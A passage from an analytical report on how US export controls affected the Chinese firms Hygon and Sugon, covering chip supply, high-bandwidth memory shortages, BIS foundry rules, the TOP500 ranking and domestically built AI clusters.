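Unsold processors probably make up little of the stock. Hygon says it plans production about six months ahead and stores wafers and other materials in advance. In 2025 it sold almost 99 processors for every 100 it produced, so finished chips made up little of the stock it added that year.

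Even with a year's worth of stock, Hygon may be short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory placed beside AI accelerators. 中财网's *海光信息Q4业绩提速在即 新一代CPU DCU落地放量* (2026), an unsigned digest of research by unnamed brokers, attributes slower growth in the third quarter to an HBM shortage and late deliveries. An HBM shortage would hold up DCUs rather than ordinary server processors. Hygon's revenue growth did slow, from about two-thirds in the first half of the year to 45% in the third quarter, but its quarterly report does not mention HBM.

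If the shortage is real, the 2019 listing is probably not the main cause. BIS has restricted HBM sales to all of China since December 2024, so Hygon's unlisted Chinese competitors face the same problem. Footnote 4 gives foreign memory makers another reason to refuse to sell to Hygon.

Hygon is getting enough chips to increase its sales by more than half, but its accounts also point to stockpiling. It is borrowing and paying early because it expects parts to remain scarce. The accounts do not show how long Hygon could keep operating if its foundry stopped deliveries, because the published totals do not separate wafers from memory and other parts.

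### The foundry rules of 2025 and 2026

BIS has since made it harder for Chinese companies to order advanced chips abroad through a firm that is not on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), announced on January 15, 2025, put more responsibility on foundries and packaging companies. Unless they can show otherwise, they must treat a logic chip made at about 16 nm or below as a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome this presumption in three ways:

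1. A designer approved or authorised by BIS confirms that the chip falls below the performance limit.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and verifies the number of transistors.
3. An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

The transistor count matters because a foundry can check it without relying on the customer's description of the chip.

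A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows these options for chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. An unlisted Chinese designer therefore has fewer ways to use a foreign foundry.

Neither rule changed much for Hygon's own orders, because footnote 4 had already required foreign foundries to get a licence to fill them, whatever the chip's performance. The rules matter more if Hygon was getting foreign-made chips through an intermediary, but no public evidence shows that it was.

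On November 20, the day after the new rule took effect, Hygon said its supply chain was stable and work on its next processors and DCUs was on schedule. In the same statement, carried by the financial news service Yicai, Hygon said it had spent 235 million yuan on a share buyback the previous day. Hygon had an obvious interest in reassuring shareholders, and it did not say who makes its chips or how much capacity it has secured. Still, the claim is plausible because Hygon had been under the stricter footnote 4 rule for four years.

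Other Chinese AI chip designers were more explicit than Hygon about their suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame cited domestic partners on the same day as Hygon's statement, and that Biren buys manufacturing and packaging in China. BIS had listed Biren in October 2023. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, that round of listings barred foundries anywhere from sending chips to the listed companies.

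The new rule could hurt Hygon indirectly by sending more designers to the few Chinese factories that can make advanced chips. Hygon would then have to compete with those designers for wafers and packaging. An industry analyst told Yicai that designers with plenty of orders may have to reconsider how much manufacturing capacity they can get, and when. Hygon's 5.9 billion yuan in prepayments may give it some protection, depending on how much of that has gone to its foundry.

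## Sugon's computers: absence from the TOP500 and the change of suppliers

Before the listing, most of the chips in Sugon's computers came from Intel. Its suppliers after that are harder to trace, because its new machines stopped appearing in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by measured speed. Entry is voluntary, so a machine may be missing because it was never built or because its owner chose not to enter it.

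### Sugon's machines in June 2019

TOP500 (2019) published its June list five days before BIS announced its listing of Sugon. The list included 63 Sugon systems, more than any vendor except Lenovo and Inspur. Intel processors ran 95.6% of the 500 systems, which leaves 22 without them, so at least 41 of Sugon's systems must have used Intel chips. The true number was probably higher, since seven of the 22 had IBM processors.

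Sugon also bought other parts from Intel. One of its systems, ranked 441st on the TOP500 in June 2018, connected 920 Intel Xeon processors with Omni-Path, Intel's network. Nvidia was just as dominant in accelerators, with GPUs in 125 of the 133 TOP500 systems that used accelerators in June 2019. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* credited Sugon with 10 of China's 20 fastest supercomputers and said the company was developing more with AMD, Nvidia and Intel parts.

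Sugon had built a large machine around a Hygon chip well before it lost access to Intel's. PreE, its prototype for a planned exascale computer, ranked 43rd in the TOP500 in June 2019. TechCentral.ie's *US blacklists five Chinese supercomputer firms* (2019) reports that it had more than 160,000 cores of Hygon's Dhyana processor, equivalent to about 5,000 of the 32-core chips. PreE probably joined the ranking in November 2018, the last time before 2026 that a new entry used Hygon processors, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

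### A faster machine kept off the list

Days after the listing, the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’* reported that China had withheld its newest Shuguang supercomputers from the June ranking. Shuguang is Sugon's Chinese name. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the machines were at the Computer Network Information Centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing and could exceed 200 petaflops, or 200 million billion calculations per second. Summit, the US machine that topped the ranking, had reached 148.6 petaflops. The sources said Chinese decision makers did not want to worsen the trade dispute with the United States.

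The listing cannot have caused that decision, because TOP500 published its ranking by June 17 and BIS didn't announce the listing until June 21. The restrictions took effect on June 24. Broader US pressure may well have influenced the decision, because the US and China were in a trade war and the US had restricted chip sales for Chinese supercomputers since 2015.

The report has two weaknesses. It appeared just when Chinese officials had a reason to look restrained, and its speed claim is inconsistent. The sources said the machines were more than 50% faster than the best US ones, but 200 petaflops is only 35% above Summit's result. The 200-petaflop figure may also have been a theoretical peak, in which case the machines would have roughly matched Summit, whose own peak was about 200 petaflops.

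### How Chinese machines left the ranking

Sugon's presence on the TOP500 list grew after the restrictions began. The November 2019 list included 71 Sugon systems, which put the company ahead of Inspur (TOP500, 2019).

| List | Chinese systems | Sugon systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 219 | 63 |
| November 2019 | 227 | 71 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 17 at most |

At least eight Sugon systems must have joined the TOP500 between June and November 2019. If ServerNews is right about the Hygon entries, none of them used Hygon processors, and they almost certainly used Intel's. This isn't evidence that Sugon broke the rules, because it could have delivered the machines before June 24 or built them from its stock of processors, which a broker estimated at one quarter's supply.

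The figure for 2026 is an upper limit. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 Chinese systems. The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built the largest, LineShine. TOP500 (2026) reports no other big Chinese system.

Much of the fall came from old machines dropping off the list without new ones replacing them. In November 2019, a system with 2.0 petaflops ranked 159th. The slowest machine on the November 2026 list has 2.857 petaflops, so more than two-thirds of the 2019 systems would be too slow for it. Most of Sugon's older entries would have dropped off even if they were all still running.

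Few new Chinese machines replaced those that dropped off the TOP500. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States had added Sugon and other supercomputer developers to its Entity List. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit, and that the aim was to avoid US attention.

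It is less clear that a general order existed. In 2022 the geographer Zhou Yu told the South China Morning Post that some Chinese universities were still sending in data (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). A rule or understanding that covered only the most sensitive machines would fit both accounts.

Fear of further sanctions is the most plausible motive, and Sugon's listing probably added to that fear. But the listing of five organisations is unlikely to explain the fall by itself, because China's total dropped by more than 90% and most of the systems on the 2019 lists came from companies other than Sugon.

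China began submitting its top machines to the TOP500 again in June 2026, when LineShine entered in first place with 2.198 exaflops. Tom's Hardware notes that LineShine has no Western parts that the US government could block, and that its builders reportedly used no public money.

A smaller Chinese system, China Telecom's CTyun HPC, followed in November. It uses 56-core Hygon C86 7493 processors and accelerators from MetaX, another Chinese designer. China Telecom was evidently willing to publicise a machine with chips from a company on the Entity List, so being on that list does not in itself keep a supplier's chips out of the ranking.

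Sugon has not avoided all public benchmarks. In a 2026 press release, it announced that its ParaStor F9000 storage system had come first in both production categories of the IO500, a storage ranking.

### What became of the exascale machine

In March 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that computing centres in Qingdao, Tianjin and Shenzhen would complete exascale machines in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Sugon's machine was probably meant for Shenzhen, since the teams behind the Sunway and Tianhe computers were working with the other two sites. Shenzhen now has an exascale machine, LineShine, but it uses Arm-based processors and was not built by Sugon.

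Observers long assumed that the listing had halted Sugon's project indefinitely, but some later reports suggested that a third Chinese exascale computer had come online. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported in *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* that China had completed prototypes of three exascale computers, one of them from Sugon. The Sugon machine may have been only PreE, which was a prototype.

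Scientific papers give better evidence, because researchers usually describe the machines they used. The Sunway and Tianhe successors never appeared in the TOP500, but outsiders know of them through papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes running one program on both machines and lists a peak of 1.6 exaflops for Tianhe-3 and 1.5 exaflops for the new Sunway machine.

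ORISE, the only Hygon-based computer in the study by Han and colleagues, has a peak of 0.2 exaflops, yet they call it the most advanced GPU-based supercomputer in China. They would hardly have written that if they had known of a working Sugon machine with Hygon accelerators that was five times as fast. Sugon most likely did not complete its exascale computer as planned, or did not open it to ordinary researchers.

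The listing was one of several obstacles. Sugon had reportedly planned to use AMD's Zen 2 design, but before BIS acted, AMD had already ruled out licensing it to Hygon. Sugon could have used Hygon's own later processors instead, but it would have had to revise its system design and wait for them.

### Inside ORISE

ORISE shows what a large computer with Hygon chips in both main roles can do. Han and colleagues describe 7,086 nodes, each with:

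- one 32-core Hygon C86 7185 processor, whose number suggests the first, Zen-based generation;
- four Hygon DCU accelerators with 16 GB of memory each, comparable to AMD's MI60 class of GPUs;
- 128 GB of main memory;
- a connection to the other nodes at 200 gigabits per second.

That makes 28,344 accelerators in total. Spread across them, the machine's 200-petaflop peak comes to about 7 teraflops each.

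The program simulated how the steel in a nuclear reactor vessel degrades as individual atoms move. Running it on all 7,086 nodes instead of 128, about 55 times as many, made it 52.2 times faster. It reached 80 petaflops on the full machine, which Han and colleagues describe as 40% of the peak.

The comparison overstates ORISE's performance because the peak is for 64-bit arithmetic, the standard for scientific work, while the program mixed 32-bit and 16-bit calculations, which chips can generally do faster. The figure also covers only the neural network at the program's core, so it cannot be compared with a TOP500 result. The scaling is more impressive, though the program's design helped by keeping communication between nodes low.

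ORISE could be the machine that China withheld in 2019. Its peak speed matches the figure the newspaper's sources gave, and its processor generation fits the date. But Han and colleagues describe the hardware without naming its builder or location, so the match does not show that Sugon built it.

### Replacing the American parts

After June 2019, Sugon could sell from stock, switch customers to machines with Hygon chips, or lose Intel-based business to companies not on the US Entity List, such as Nettrix. In terms of software, Intel's server processors were the easiest part to replace, because Hygon's also use x86 and run most of the same programs. Nvidia's accelerators were harder to replace because much scientific and AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

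Sugon's recent AI clusters show how far it has replaced its foreign suppliers. On December 18, 2025, Sugon presented the scaleX, a 10,000-GPU cluster, in Kunshan. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* (2025) describes it as domestically built. In July 2026 Sugon launched a cluster ten times that size, the Sugon 8000, also called Dengfeng. Zhang (2026) calls it "fully domestic" in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

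*A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the Sugon 8000 in more detail. It was written by a group that includes staff of the national supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou. The table combines their description with Zhang's and with Sugon's account of its product range.

| Part | What the Sugon 8000 uses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Hygon BW1000 | Chinese design, foundry undisclosed |
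| Accelerator memory | 64 GB of HBM2e | Manufacturer unconfirmed |
| Main processor | Probably Hygon | Chinese design, according to Zhang |
| Network | scaleFabric | Chinese design, chip factory unconfirmed |
| Storage | ParaStor | Sugon product, source of the memory chips unconfirmed |
| Cooling | Probably liquid | Sugon sells liquid-cooled systems |

Zhang writes that the chips, computing systems, storage and networking are "Chinese-designed". This is a narrower claim than "fully domestic", because a foreign factory can make a chip that a Chinese company designed. The origin of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most doubtful, because South Korean and US companies have dominated HBM production and BIS restricts sales to China. Hygon could be using Chinese memory or foreign memory it bought earlier.

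It is unclear whether the cluster that opened in July contains 100,000 accelerators. Zhang cites figures from the research firm IDC that imply sales of about 2 million data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Hygon's 3% share would be roughly 60,000, well short of 100,000. Hygon may have delivered many of the cards earlier, or IDC may have missed some. The cluster may also be only partly filled, since Sugon's claim, as Zhang reports it, is that it can support more than 100,000 cards.

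Moving software off Nvidia GPUs can require rewriting it, as Fan and colleagues found with FBPIC, a program that simulates particle accelerators. Its GPU code relied on a tool for CUDA whose developers no longer maintained the version for AMD-style chips, so the team rewrote the most demanding parts in a form that both Nvidia GPUs and DCUs can run. On the V100, an older Nvidia GPU, the new code ran 1.32 to 1.54 times as fast as the original.

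On the DCUs, four accelerators finished a fixed problem only 1.88 times as fast as one. When the problem grew along with the hardware, four accelerators did 2.72 times the work of one. Communication and synchronisation between nodes were the main limits as the number of processes grew. These figures come from one program on a handful of cards, and the ORISE result shows that other programs scale far better. The number of cards in a cluster is therefore a poor guide to how fast a given program will run.

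In December 2025, Sugon and Hygon dropped a merger that would have combined chip design and computer building in one company. None of the reasons Sugon's president gave for ending it concerned US export rules. Sugon showed the scaleX about a week later, so it evidently did not need the merger to build large systems with Hygon's accelerators.

### Did the restrictions help Chinese suppliers?

The best argument that the restrictions helped Chinese chip designers is that they increased demand for Chinese chips. A Chinese designer struggles to win customers while Intel and Nvidia offer faster products with better software. Once a large buyer such as Sugon can no longer order those products, the Chinese designer gains sales and money for its next chip, and engineers have to make their programs run on its hardware. Fan and colleagues' rewrite of FBPIC is a small example, since the next DCU user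 who needs the program will not have to repeat the work.

The Tianhe supercomputer is a precedent. Tom's Hardware noted in 2019 that many people credited earlier US limits on Intel chips with pushing China to develop its own chips for it. By June 2019 the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, combined Intel processors with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000. Its builders had not replaced every American part, which suggests that the restrictions influenced which parts they chose to replace. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports a similar finding about Chinese technology more widely.

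A counterargument is that China would have moved to domestic suppliers anyway. AMD and Hygon formed their ventures in 2016 with the Chinese server market in mind, and the government was already known to favour domestic suppliers. PreE was running on Hygon processors before the listing. Within days of the announcement, the science ministry's newspaper said the restrictions would not be decisive because Chinese companies could already make the key components. The newspaper had an interest in saying so, but PreE's use of Hygon processors gives the claim some support.

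AI has since increased demand for almost every supplier. Zhang cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will rise 83% in 2026, to 5 million. Third-quarter revenue rose 367% at MetaX and 1,774% at Moore Threads, another GPU designer, both from much smaller bases than Hygon's. Growth this large does not depend on orders that Sugon could no longer place with Intel.

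The reply is a stronger argument against the effect of the 2019 listing than against the effect of US controls as a whole. Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, and IDC attributes this partly to export controls, which by then applied to buyers across China. AI demand explains why the market grew, but without the controls much more of that growth would probably have gone to Nvidia. The listing had a narrower effect. It probably sped up Sugon's move to Hygon chips, which had already begun, and made Sugon more dependent on Hygon.

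US export controls send customers to Hygon but also limit how many accelerators it can deliver, because they restrict Chinese access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. Analysts quoted in Zhang's article name HBM, advanced packaging and factory capacity as constraints on supply. Zhang also cites an estimate that China accounts for 20% to 30% of world demand for AI chips but only 6% of supply.
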